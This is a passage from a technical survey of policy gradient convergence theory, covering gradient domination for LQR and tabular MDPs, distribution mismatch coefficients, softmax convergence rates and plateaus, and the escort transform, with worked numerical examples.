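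To compare $K$ with $K^*$, Fazel and colleagues add up advantages along the optimal controller's path, as in the performance difference lemma. The advantage of a different action in state $x$ is a quadratic function of that action. Completing the square shows that one change of action can save at most $x^\top E_K^\top(R+B^\top P_KB)^{-1}E_K\,x$. Summing these savings over the optimal path, and then using the gradient formula to replace $E_K$, gives

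$$C(K) - C(K^*) \;\le\; \frac{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}{\sigma_0^2\,\sigma_{\min}(R)}\;\|\nabla C(K)\|_F^2.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(R)$ is the smallest singular value of $R$, and $\sigma_0$ is the smallest singular value of $\mathbb E\,x_0x_0^\top$, which measures how well the starting states cover every direction. The fraction compares the states visited under the optimal controller with the starting states, much as the distribution mismatch coefficient does for finite MDPs.

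Convergence is fast because the inequality squares the gradient. On a smooth function, a gradient step lowers the cost by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, and by the inequality, that amount is at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The error therefore shrinks geometrically, called a linear rate in optimization, and the number of updates needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

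$C$ isn't smooth everywhere, because it rises to infinity at the edge of the set of stabilising controllers. For example, consider the one-variable system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, with cost $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ per step and a starting state of 1 or −1. The controller $u = -kx$ has total cost $(1+k^2)/(2k-k^2)$ for $k$ between 0 and 2, and infinite cost otherwise. The best choice is $k \approx 0.618$, with a cost of about 1.618. At $k = 0.01$ the cost is about 50 and the slope about −5,000, so a gradient step with step size 0.001 would move $k$ to about 5, where the system is unstable. Near the optimum, a step size hundreds of times larger would be safe.

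Fazel and colleagues deal with this by choosing a step size small enough, given the initial cost, that the cost never rises. Every later controller then stays away from the edge. For gradient descent they prove that the number of updates is at most

$$\frac{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}{\sigma_0}\,\log\frac{C(K_0)-C(K^*)}{\varepsilon}$$

times a polynomial in the initial cost and the sizes of the system's matrices. The theorem doesn't spell out the polynomial, so it gives no number of updates for a particular system. The Gauss–Newton method, which uses more information about the system to rescale the gradient, needs no such factor. In the one-variable example, starting from $k = 0.01$, that bound gives 13 updates for an error of 0.001.

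The paper also covers the case where $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ are unknown. The algorithm makes many small random changes to $K$, simulates each for a limited time, and estimates the gradient from how the costs vary. With high probability, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal cost using a number of simulated runs that is polynomial in the problem's parameters and $1/\varepsilon$. Fazel and colleagues chose this estimator over REINFORCE for technical reasons, though they thought REINFORCE might well have lower variance.

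### Training without a stabilising controller

These theorems have two requirements. First, the starting states must cover every direction, so that $\sigma_0 > 0$. Otherwise the state might never move in some direction, and the gradient would contain no information about how $K$ should act there. Random disturbances in the dynamics would work just as well. Second, the initial controller must be stabilising, meaning that its cost is finite, because there is no gradient to follow where the cost is infinite. For an unstable system, finding such a controller may be a large part of the problem. Fazel and colleagues noted that methods which first estimate a model don't need a stabilising controller to start from, and that the assumption "may be inherent to local search procedures."

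Policy gradient methods can find a stabilising controller without being given one to start from. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) starts from the zero controller, which does nothing, and adds a discount factor $\gamma$. If an uncontrolled state doubles at every step, its quadratic cost quadruples, but the discounted total is still finite for any $\gamma$ below 1/4. Gradient descent can therefore start at a small $\gamma$ and find a nearly optimal controller for that discounted problem. The new controller also has finite cost at a slightly larger $\gamma$, so the method raises $\gamma$ and repeats until it reaches 1. How quickly it can raise $\gamma$ depends on the system. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) extends the method to finding one controller that stabilises a collection of sampled systems.

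Both methods assume that the controller observes the full state. In *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026) consider a controller that receives only some measurements $y_t = Cx_t$, where $C$ is now a matrix. This problem is harder because gradient domination generally fails, the cost function can have saddle points, and the set of stabilising controllers may consist of disconnected pieces.

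Zhang and colleagues therefore aim only for a stabilising controller, not the best one. Their algorithm also starts from zero with a small $\gamma$. At each value of $\gamma$ it descends until the estimated gradient is small, then raises $\gamma$, by less when the estimated cost is higher. The cost only has to be low enough for the next increase, not near its minimum. The number of simulated runs is of order $m^2p^2/\varepsilon^4$, where $m$ is the number of inputs, $p$ is the number of measurements, and $\varepsilon$ is the gradient size at which each descent stops.

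This bound also has a hidden constant, a polynomial in $\bar J$, the largest cost of any controller with a small gradient at any of the discount factors. Zhang and colleagues prove that $\bar J$ is finite for one class of single-input systems and otherwise assume it. They still require the covariance of the starting states to be the identity matrix. In simulations, the algorithm stabilised a three-variable system in 20 runs and a linearised model of a pole balanced on a cart in 10 runs, although the cart model doesn't meet their conditions for a finite $\bar J$.

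### Deriving gradient domination for finite MDPs

In the simplest setting for finite MDPs, the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Agarwal and colleagues derive gradient domination for this setting in four steps. As before, $\rho$ is the starting distribution for measuring performance and $\mu$ is the one for training. The gradient with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ is $d^\pi_\mu(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$.

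The performance difference lemma writes the distance from the best value as a sum of the current policy's advantages, weighted by the optimal policy's states and actions. No action has a larger advantage than the one that looks best to the current policy, so

$$V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\,\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

The weights are still the optimal policy's visits, while the gradient contains the current policy's visits. To exchange them, multiply and divide each term by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ and take out the largest ratio:

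$$V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \;\le\; \left(\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\right)\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\,\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

This step introduces the mismatch between the states the two policies visit. It is valid because the policy's average advantage in each state is zero, so the largest advantage there is never negative.

The remaining sum is a slope. If the policy moves from $\pi$ towards another policy $\bar\pi$, the value initially changes at the rate $(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu)$. This slope is steepest when $\bar\pi$ always takes the action with the largest advantage, and it then equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$.

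Finally, replacing $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ with its lower bound $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ removes the current policy from the ratio:

$$V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu).$$

The term in large brackets is the distribution mismatch coefficient, denoted $D$ from here on. The argument is Kakade and Langford's, restated in terms of the gradient so that general theorems about finding stationary points apply directly.

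Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, reached the same conclusion at about the same time by analyzing policy iteration. This classical algorithm repeatedly switches to the actions that would be best if the current policy were followed from the next step on. The value of a one-step change, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is a linear function of the new action probabilities. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of this average at the current policy equals the gradient of the long-run objective.

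Suppose no direction improves the long-run objective. Then no direction improves the linear function either, and because it is linear, it is already at its maximum. Policy iteration therefore can't improve the policy in any state the policy visits. If the starting states used in training include every state, the policy must be optimal. Bhandari and Russo conclude that for tabular MDPs the objective has no suboptimal stationary points and satisfies gradient domination.

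The argument also applies to LQR, where the one-step problem is a convex quadratic whose solution is another linear controller. In general, the set of policies must contain the result of every policy iteration step, and a complete table of probabilities always meets this condition.

### How large the mismatch coefficient can be

The mismatch coefficient is at least 1, because the distribution of training starts and the distribution of the optimal policy's visits both sum to 1. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical, and arranging that usually requires knowing the optimal policy. If training starts are uniform over the states, the coefficient is at most the number of states, because no visit frequency exceeds 1. It is infinite if the optimal policy visits any state where training never starts. Xiao (2022) gives these properties in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient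 Methods*.

The chain with a reward at its far end shows how much the start matters. With $H = 20$, the chain has 22 states and $\gamma = 20/21$, and we measure performance from $s_0$. The optimal policy goes straight to the last state and stays there, where it collects a reward at every step. It spends a discounted share $\gamma^{21} \approx 0.36$ of its time in that state and less than 0.05 in each of the others.

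If training episodes start in a uniformly random state, $\mu(s) = 1/22$ and the coefficient is 0.36 × 22 ≈ 7.9. If every episode starts in $s_0$ instead, $\mu$ is zero in the last state and the coefficient is infinite. The version of the inequality with $d^\pi_\mu$ in the denominator still gives a finite ratio, because the current policy occasionally reaches the last state. For a policy that picks all four actions equally often, the last state has a weight of about $10^{-11}$, and the ratio is about 35 billion. This ratio grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

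So gradient domination is consistent with the tiny gradients in this chain. The inequality still holds, but the factor multiplying the gradient is so large that a tiny gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### Bounds for projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent takes a gradient step on the table of probabilities and then moves to the nearest table whose rows are valid probability distributions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a step size of $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$, at least one policy found in the first $T$ updates is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value whenever

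$$T > \frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\;D^2.$$

The factors have the following sources. The smoothness constant of the objective contributes $|\mathcal A|$ and the cube of the effective horizon. The initial distance from the best value can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which adds a fourth power. Gradient domination multiplies the gradient by $D/(1-\gamma)$, and that factor is squared because the gradient norm falls only like $1/\sqrt T$. The number of states appears because the distance between two tables of probabilities can grow like $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$.

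Suppose a robot has to cross a 10×10 grid from one corner to the opposite one and then stay there, with four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. The goal is 18 steps away, so the optimal policy spends $0.99^{18} \approx 0.83$ of its discounted time there. With a uniform training start, $D$ is about 83. For $\varepsilon = 1$, one percent of the largest possible value, the bound is $1.8\times10^{20}$ updates, which would take over five million years at a million updates per second. Even with the ideal $D = 1$, the updates would take about 800 years.

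Gradient ascent may solve the grid in far fewer steps than these upper bounds. But value iteration, a standard dynamic programming method, is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy in fewer than 1,000 sweeps over the states, and it requires no more knowledge of the grid than computing exact gradients does. For a problem of this size, the theorem is useful mainly as a proof that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with each parameter.

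Xiao later reduced $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-1}$ and $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ to $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$. For the grid, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. Agarwal and colleagues apply gradient domination once, to the smallest gradient found during training, while Xiao uses a version of it at every update. The rate is still slower than the linear rate for LQR because the tabular inequality bounds the error by the size of the gradient, not its square. When the error is small, a gradient proportional to the error gives a much smaller improvement per step than one proportional to the square root of the error.

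### Softmax with and without a penalty

Gradient domination with respect to action probabilities doesn't directly extend to softmax policies. The gradient with respect to an action's logit contains an extra factor of $\pi(a|s)$, so it is close to zero when the policy assigns a good action almost no probability.

Agarwal and colleagues prevent this with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Apart from a constant, the new objective is the value $V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)$ minus $\lambda$ times the average of $\log(1/\pi_\theta(a|s))$ over all states and actions, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}-\pi_\theta(a|s)\big)$ to each logit's gradient, which pushes up the logits of actions whose probability is below $1/|\mathcal A|$.

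Suppose that the gradient of this objective has norm at most $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$, and consider an action with a positive advantage. The reward part of its gradient is also positive and can't cancel the upward push from the penalty. The push itself must therefore be small, which is possible only if the action's probability is at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. So no action that is better than the policy's average can be rare. Since its probability isn't small, a small gradient now does imply a small advantage, and the performance difference lemma gives

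$$V^*(\rho) - V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{2\lambda D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalty has to be weak for this error to be small. On the grid, guaranteeing an error of 1 requires $\lambda \approx 6\times10^{-5}$, and training has to continue until the gradient norm is below about $7.5\times10^{-8}$. Here are the resulting bounds next to the others:

| Method, with exact gradients | Updates sufficient for an error of $\varepsilon$ | Bound for the grid |
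|---|---|---|
| Projected ascent (Agarwal and colleagues) | $\dfrac{64\gamma\,\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$ | $1.8\times10^{20}$ |
| Projected ascent (Xiao) | $O\!\left(\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert D^2}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon}\right)$ | depends on the constant |
| Softmax with log barrier (Agarwal and colleagues) | $\dfrac{320\,\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2 D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$ | $3.6\times10^{23}$ |
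| Plain softmax (Agarwal and colleagues) | none; convergence in the limit | none |

Practitioners more often use an entropy bonus, which also rewards randomness but never exceeds $\log|\mathcal A|$ in any state. It therefore penalizes small probabilities much less than the log barrier does, and the proof for the log barrier doesn't apply to it. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether an entropy bonus also gives a polynomial bound.

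They prove that softmax policy gradient without any penalty converges to the optimal value from every state, provided that $\mu$ is positive everywhere and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$. With steps this small, each update raises the value of every state, so the values must converge. If the limit weren't optimal, some action in some state would keep a positive advantage forever. Since the gradient tends to zero, that action's probability would have to tend to zero too. But its logit eventually only rises, so this could happen only if the logits of other actions grew without bound. The main part of the proof shows that the updates can't produce this.

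A proof by contradiction about the limit does not show how long the algorithm takes to reach it. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time is exponential in some relevant quantities, such as the number of states.

### Why the proofs assume so much

The tabular proofs make three strong assumptions: exact gradients, a separate parameter for each state and action, and training starts that cover every state.

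Bhandari and Russo assume exact gradients because they are studying the shape of the objective, which matters for any local search method. They also point out that, under regularity conditions, noisy updates with shrinking step sizes usually converge to the same limit as exact ones. This doesn't bound the number of samples required.

The full table can represent the optimal policy, so any failure to reach it comes from optimization rather than representation. The table is also why the bounds contain $|\mathcal S|$. A system described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a table with four actions per state would need over four billion parameters.

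The coverage assumption is harder to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if rewards are rare and a policy never reaches one, its gradient is zero no matter how bad the policy is. With softmax, learning may also keep slowing down in a state where no training episode starts, much as it did in Kakade and Langford's two-state example. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether plain softmax still converges in that case. Bhandari and Russo set exploration aside by assuming a simulator that can start episodes in all the important regions.

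LQR needs much less coverage. For a system with 100 state variables, starting states in 100 independent directions are enough, even though there are infinitely many states, because a linear controller's behaviour in those directions determines its behaviour everywhere. To make this precise, Bhandari and Russo replace the mismatch coefficient with a quantity that is large only if the starting states cover the directions very unevenly or the optimal controller is barely stable.

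### Stopping and inventory problems

Some operations research problems have similarly helpful structure. In Bhandari and Russo's optimal stopping problem, a seller receives a sequence of offers and accepts the first one above a threshold, which may depend on market conditions. The counterpart of the mismatch coefficient is at most 1 if training episodes start from the long-run distribution of offers and market conditions that arises when the seller never accepts. These starting points can be simulated without knowing the optimal policy. The other constant in the gradient domination inequality is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability density of an offer, which is 1 if offers are uniform.

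They also study a shop that restocks to a target level each period and show that every stationary point is optimal. They give no convergence rate for this problem and leave gradient domination in finite-horizon problems to future work.

Chen, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Landscape of Policy Optimization for Finite Horizon MDPs*, prove a form of gradient domination for a class of finite-horizon problems, with a constant that is polynomial in the number of periods. Their examples include inventory control when demand depends on changing market conditions, and a firm deciding when to raise or lower its cash balance. Given this property, policy gradient converges at a linear rate with exact gradients. With sampled gradients, it needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and this number is also polynomial in the horizon. A 2014 analysis of a related gradient method for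 such problems had a sample bound that grew exponentially with the horizon.

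## 2020: a 1/t rate for softmax policy gradient and the constant inside it

Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges in the limit, and within a year Mei and colleagues proved a 1/t rate. The proof of the rate uses a form of gradient domination whose constant depends on the policy and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Gradient domination with a varying constant

In a bandit with best arm $a^*$, let $\delta = r(a^*) - \bar r$ be the error, the gap between the best reward and the policy's mean reward. The gradient for the best arm's logit is $\pi(a^*)\,(r(a^*)-\bar r)$, which is $\pi(a^*)\,\delta$. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so

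$$\|\nabla_\theta \bar r\| \;\ge\; \pi(a^*)\,\delta.$$

This kind of bound is called a Łojasiewicz inequality. Mei and colleagues call this one non-uniform because the factor in front of the error depends on the current policy. A small gradient implies a small error when the best arm has probability 0.5, but when that probability is $10^{-6}$, the error can be large even if the gradient is small.

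No proof can remove the factor. Suppose three arms have rewards 5, 4 and 4, and the policy gives them probabilities $2\epsilon$, $1/2-2\epsilon$ and $1/2$. For small $\epsilon$, the error is $1-2\epsilon$, close to 1, but the gradient has norm at most $3\epsilon$. Any valid lower bound on the gradient norm in terms of the error must therefore include a factor that shrinks with the best arm's probability.

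### From the inequality to a rate

The other ingredient is smoothness. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mean reward is smooth in the logits with constant 5/2, so an update with step size 2/5 raises it by at least a fifth of the squared gradient norm. The best arm's probability never falls below the optimal-action constant $c$, so the inequality gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \;\le\; \delta_t - \frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2.$$

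Dividing by $\delta_t\delta_{t+1}$ shows that $1/\delta$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ per update. It is at least 1 to begin with, so after $t$ updates

$$\delta_t \;\le\; \frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

(The paper's final theorem leaves out the 5, but the lemma behind it includes it.)

This is a 1/t rate only if $c$ is positive, which would fail if the best arm's probability kept falling towards zero. Mei and colleagues rule this out using Agarwal and colleagues' theorem that this probability tends to 1. Since the probability is also always positive, it has a positive minimum. But the theorem gives no rate, so the proof that relies on it doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

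They also show that once the best arm's logit is rising at least as fast as every other logit, it continues to do so, and the arm's probability never falls again. Every run reaches this stage after a finite number of updates, so $c$ is the lowest probability up to that point. How long this takes, and how low the probability falls in the meantime, depends on the run.

### Starting from equal probabilities

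If all $K$ arms start with equal probability, the best arm has the largest gradient because it has the largest advantage. The run is therefore in the favourable regime from the first update. The best arm's probability only rises, so $c$ is $1/K$ and the error is at most $5K^2/t$.

This bound can still be far too high. Suppose one of 1,000 arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The bound guarantees an error of 0.01 after 500 million updates, but iterating the update with step size 0.4 reaches that error after about 2,800. The proof uses a probability of 0.001 for the best arm at every update, although the actual probability reaches 0.99 by the end.

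*A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) avoids part of this loss by treating training as a continuous flow. Its bound replaces $c^2t$ with the integral of the best arm's squared probability over time, which grows quickly once the arm becomes likely. In the example with 1,000 arms, the bound is almost exact. Bounding the integral by its starting rate brings back the factor $K^2$, which Walton calls very pessimistic.

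The waiting time in the example grows in proportion to $K$, not $K^2$. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for step sizes up to 1, softmax gradient ascent on some problems stays at least 0.9 below the best value for a number of updates proportional to the number of available actions.

### Three arms and a bad start

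With unequal starting probabilities, $c$ can be much smaller than $1/K$. Mei and colleagues demonstrate this with three arms that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The mean reward is 0.149, so the gradients are:

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
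| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The best arm has the largest advantage, but the second arm is five times as likely, so its logit rises over four times as fast. As the worst arm loses probability, the second arm gains most of it. In a run with step size 0.4, the best arm's probability rises to about 0.03 by the 40th update, when the second arm already has more than half. After 100 updates the second arm has about 0.95 and the best arm about 0.013. The best arm's probability then keeps falling, to about 0.004 near update 2,000.

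Mei and Osband (2026) call this mechanism self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, where they use the same example to test a changed update rule. When the second arm has nearly all the probability, occasional pulls of the worst arm keep the mean reward slightly below the second arm's own reward of 0.9, which gives the second arm a small positive advantage. The update multiplies each arm's advantage by its probability, so this small advantage counts almost in full, while the best arm's larger advantage is multiplied by less than 0.01.

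The trap weakens only as the worst arm becomes less likely. Near this corner, the best arm's gradient is about $0.1\,\pi(1)$ and the second arm's is about $0.8\,\pi(3)-0.1\,\pi(1)$, so the best arm starts to catch up once it is four times as likely as the worst arm. This takes a long time because the worst arm's logit falls in proportion to its own probability, which means the fall slows as the arm becomes rarer. Even after that, the best arm's probability has to rise from 0.004, and Mei and colleagues report that the escape takes more than 7,000 updates in total.

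The bound also holds here, but it is loose. Since $c$ can't exceed the starting probability of 0.01, the bound is at least $50{,}000/t$, and with the actual minimum of about 0.004 it is roughly $350{,}000/t$. Always pulling the second arm gives an error of 0.1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the policy has left this corner until about 3.5 million updates, several hundred times as many as the escape takes.

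Swapping the starting probabilities of the first two arms removes the delay. From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the best arm's first gradient is 0.042 and the second arm's is 0.007, and the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. Both runs have the same rewards and nearly the same mean reward at the start (0.153 and 0.149), so an observer couldn't tell from either that one run will take at least 70 times as long.

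### The theorem for MDPs

For an MDP, Mei and colleagues keep only the gradient components that belong to the optimal action $a^*(s)$ in each state. Comparing these with the error through the performance difference lemma, as in the proof for projected ascent, gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\min_s \pi_\theta(a^*(s)|s)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}\;\max_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)/d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)}\;\big[V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\big].$$

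If training can start in every state and the step size is $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, then

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{16\,|\mathcal S|}{c^2\,(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\left(\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\mu(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)^{2}\max_s\frac{1}{\mu(s)}.$$

The factors come from different steps of the proof:

- $|\mathcal S|$ is the square of the $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ in the inequality, which arises from comparing the length of a vector with the sum of its entries.
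- Smoothness contributes the 16 and three of the six powers of the effective horizon.
- Two more powers come from replacing the current policy's visits with the training starts, at a cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the proof then squares. The mismatch coefficient appears squared for the same reason.
- The last power and the factor $1/\mu(s)$ convert an error measured from the training starts $\mu$ into one measured from $\rho$.
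- $1/c^2$ is the square of the smallest optimal-action probability, as in the bandit.

For an MDP the size of the 10×10 grid, with $\gamma = 0.99$, uniform training starts, and small differences in reward to break ties between equally short routes, the mismatch coefficient is about 91. Everything in the bound except $c$ and $t$ then multiplies to $1.3\times10^{21}$. The bound for an error of 1 would be $2\times10^{22}$ updates if $c$ stayed at 1/4, which is more than for projected ascent and less than for the log barrier, and about $10^{27}$ if $c$ fell to 0.001. As a function of $\varepsilon$ alone, the bound improves on both of Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, because it grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that, in exchange, it has an extra dependence on the MDP and the initialization, through $c$.

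The theorem assumes that training can start in every state, and Agarwal and colleagues had asked whether this was necessary. Mei and colleagues answered with an MDP made of separate bandits, in which every action leads back to the same state. If training never starts in one of these states, its logits never change, so the policy there can stay bad forever. Mei and colleagues settled the question only for MDPs with disconnected parts and left it open for unichain MDPs, in which the states that recur in the long run form a single connected set under every policy.

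### Why nobody can read off c in advance

The number of states, the discount factor and the training starts are part of the problem, so they can be put into the formula before training begins. The constant $c$ is a minimum over all the policies that training passes through, which may take thousands or millions of updates, and it depends on the rewards, the transitions, the starting logits and the step size. In general, finding $c$ requires running the algorithm, and the bound is no longer needed once that is done.

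For three arms with rewards $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$, Mei and colleagues show that the best arm's probability can no longer fall once its ratio to the worst arm's probability is at least $(r_2-r_3)/(2(r_1-r_2))$. This threshold grows as the top two rewards get closer. How low the probability falls before then still depends on the run.

In a bandit, a uniform start avoids the problem because rewards are fixed, so the best arm has the largest advantage at every step. In an MDP, an action's advantage depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose that in state $s_0$, stopping gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, while continuing gives no reward and leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, the right action gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and both end the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing is worth 0.9 to a policy that always picks the right action in $s_1$, so continuing is optimal. But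 a uniform policy picks the right action only half the time, which makes continuing worth 0.45. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the probability of continuing below 1/2. That probability starts to rise again only once the policy picks the right action in $s_1$ more than two-thirds of the time.

When training starts are split equally between the two states, the policy learns $s_1$ quickly, and the probability of continuing dips only to about 0.49. If learning in $s_1$ took longer, the gradient would favour stopping for longer and the probability would fall further. In a long chain, the policy may have to learn the next state before it can learn the current one. Li and colleagues later used such a chain to prove that $c$ can become extremely small even from a uniform start.

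### The rate itself cannot improve

Mei and colleagues also prove that softmax policy gradient can't converge faster than 1/t. In a bandit with reward gap $\Delta$ between the best arm and the next, the error is at least $\Delta$ times the probability of pulling a wrong arm. The gradient can't be much larger than that probability, so its norm is at most $\sqrt2\,\delta/\Delta$. An update with a bounded step size then lowers the error by at most a constant times $\delta^2$, and $1/\delta$ can grow only by a bounded amount per update. For step sizes up to 1 and all sufficiently large $t$,

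$$\delta_t \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta^2}{6\,t}.$$

For the bandit with rewards 1 and 0, starting from equal probabilities, the error is roughly $1.3/t$. This lies between the lower bound of $0.17/t$ and the upper bound of $20/t$.

A similar lower bound holds for every MDP in which each state has a single best action:

$$V^*(\mu)-V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\gamma)^5(\Delta^*)^2}{12\,t},$$

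where $\Delta^*$ is the smallest difference in any state between the long-run values of the best and second-best actions under optimal play afterwards. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on $t$, but not in their constants. With 10 arms, a uniform start and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bandit bounds are $500/t$ and about $0.0017/t$, which differ by a factor of 300,000. Mei and colleagues call this difference large and leave closing it as an open problem.

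For MDPs with long horizons, the lower bound is too small to explain slow training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta^* = 1$, it implies only that reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least $8\times10^{-10}$ updates. Li and colleagues point out this weakness and note that the formula doesn't include the number of states. The bound shows that the error eventually falls no faster than 1/t, but gives no estimate of how long the plateaus before that can last.

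The same paper proves that adding an entropy bonus gives a linear rate, which answers another of Agarwal and colleagues' questions. But training then converges to a policy that is optimal for the modified objective, and the constant in the exponent also depends on the initialization.

### Plateaus in bandits

A second 2020 paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, examines the delays. Its first experiment used six arms, random rewards and random starting policies. In 20 runs with exact gradients, some policies quickly gave the best arm a probability of 0.99, while others hadn't reached that level after 30,000 updates. The slow runs eventually converged, but took orders of magnitude longer. The paper calls the corners of the policy space that attract and delay training "softmax gravity wells".

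A simple case shows how the delay depends on the starting policy. Suppose the best arm's reward is $\Delta$ higher than the others', which are all equal, and the policy almost always pulls one particular suboptimal arm. Each update raises the best arm's logit by about $\eta\Delta\,\pi(a^*)$ and lowers that arm's by about the same amount. So $1/\pi(a^*)$ falls by roughly $2\eta\Delta$ per update, and escaping takes about $1/(2\eta\Delta\,\pi(a^*))$ updates. With $\Delta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.4$ and a starting probability of $10^{-6}$, that is about 12.5 million updates.

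Mei and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that, for any step sizes up to 1, some starting policies keep the error at $0.9\,\Delta$ or more for at least $C/(\Delta\,\pi_1(a^*))$ updates, where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $C$ is a positive constant. This bound scales with $1/c$, while the general upper bound scales with $1/c^2$. In the example, $c$ is $10^{-6}$, and the upper bound allows $5.6\times10^{13}$ updates to bring the error down to $0.9\,\Delta$. Much of the pessimism in $1/c^2$ thus comes from the proof, but a small starting probability for the optimal action can still make convergence slow. Larger step sizes and normalized gradients didn't fix this in their bandit experiments.

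### The escort transform

Their remedy is to change how parameters become probabilities. The escort transform replaces exponentials with powers:

$$\pi_\theta(a) = \frac{|\theta(a)|^p}{\sum_b|\theta(b)|^p}, \qquad p\ge1.$$

In a bandit, the gradient for arm $a$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta(a)} = \frac{p}{\|\theta\|_p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta(a))\;\pi(a)^{1-1/p}\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big).$$

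The softmax gradient multiplies an arm's advantage by its probability, while the escort transform multiplies it by a smaller power of that probability. With $p = 2$ the factor is the square root of the probability, so an arm with probability 0.0001 has a factor of 0.01. With $p = 1$ the probability drops out. At the bad start with three arms, the softmax update to the second arm's parameter is 4.4 times the update to the best arm's. With positive parameters, $p = 2$ reduces this ratio to about 2, and $p = 1$ makes the best arm's update slightly larger.

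The convergence bounds change accordingly. For a bandit with exact gradients, the error is at most

$$\frac{9\,K^{1/p}}{c^{\,2-2/p}\,t}$$

when $p = 1$ or $p\ge2$. As $p$ grows, this approaches the softmax rate, with $1/c^2$. At $p = 1$ it is $9K/t$ and doesn't contain $c$. The corresponding bound for MDPs also loses $c$ at $p=1$, which makes it polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the effective horizon and the quantities that measure coverage. Slow convergence from a bad start is therefore not inherent in following gradients on an MDP, since it depends on the choice of parameters.

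The escort transform requires that no parameter start at zero and that the step size grow with the squared size of the parameter vector. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) also notes that the parameters can't all be zero, because the probabilities would be undefined. Setting $p = 1$ gives the best dependence on $c$, but the formula then has a kink at zero, and training curves in the experiments were smoother for $p\ge2$.

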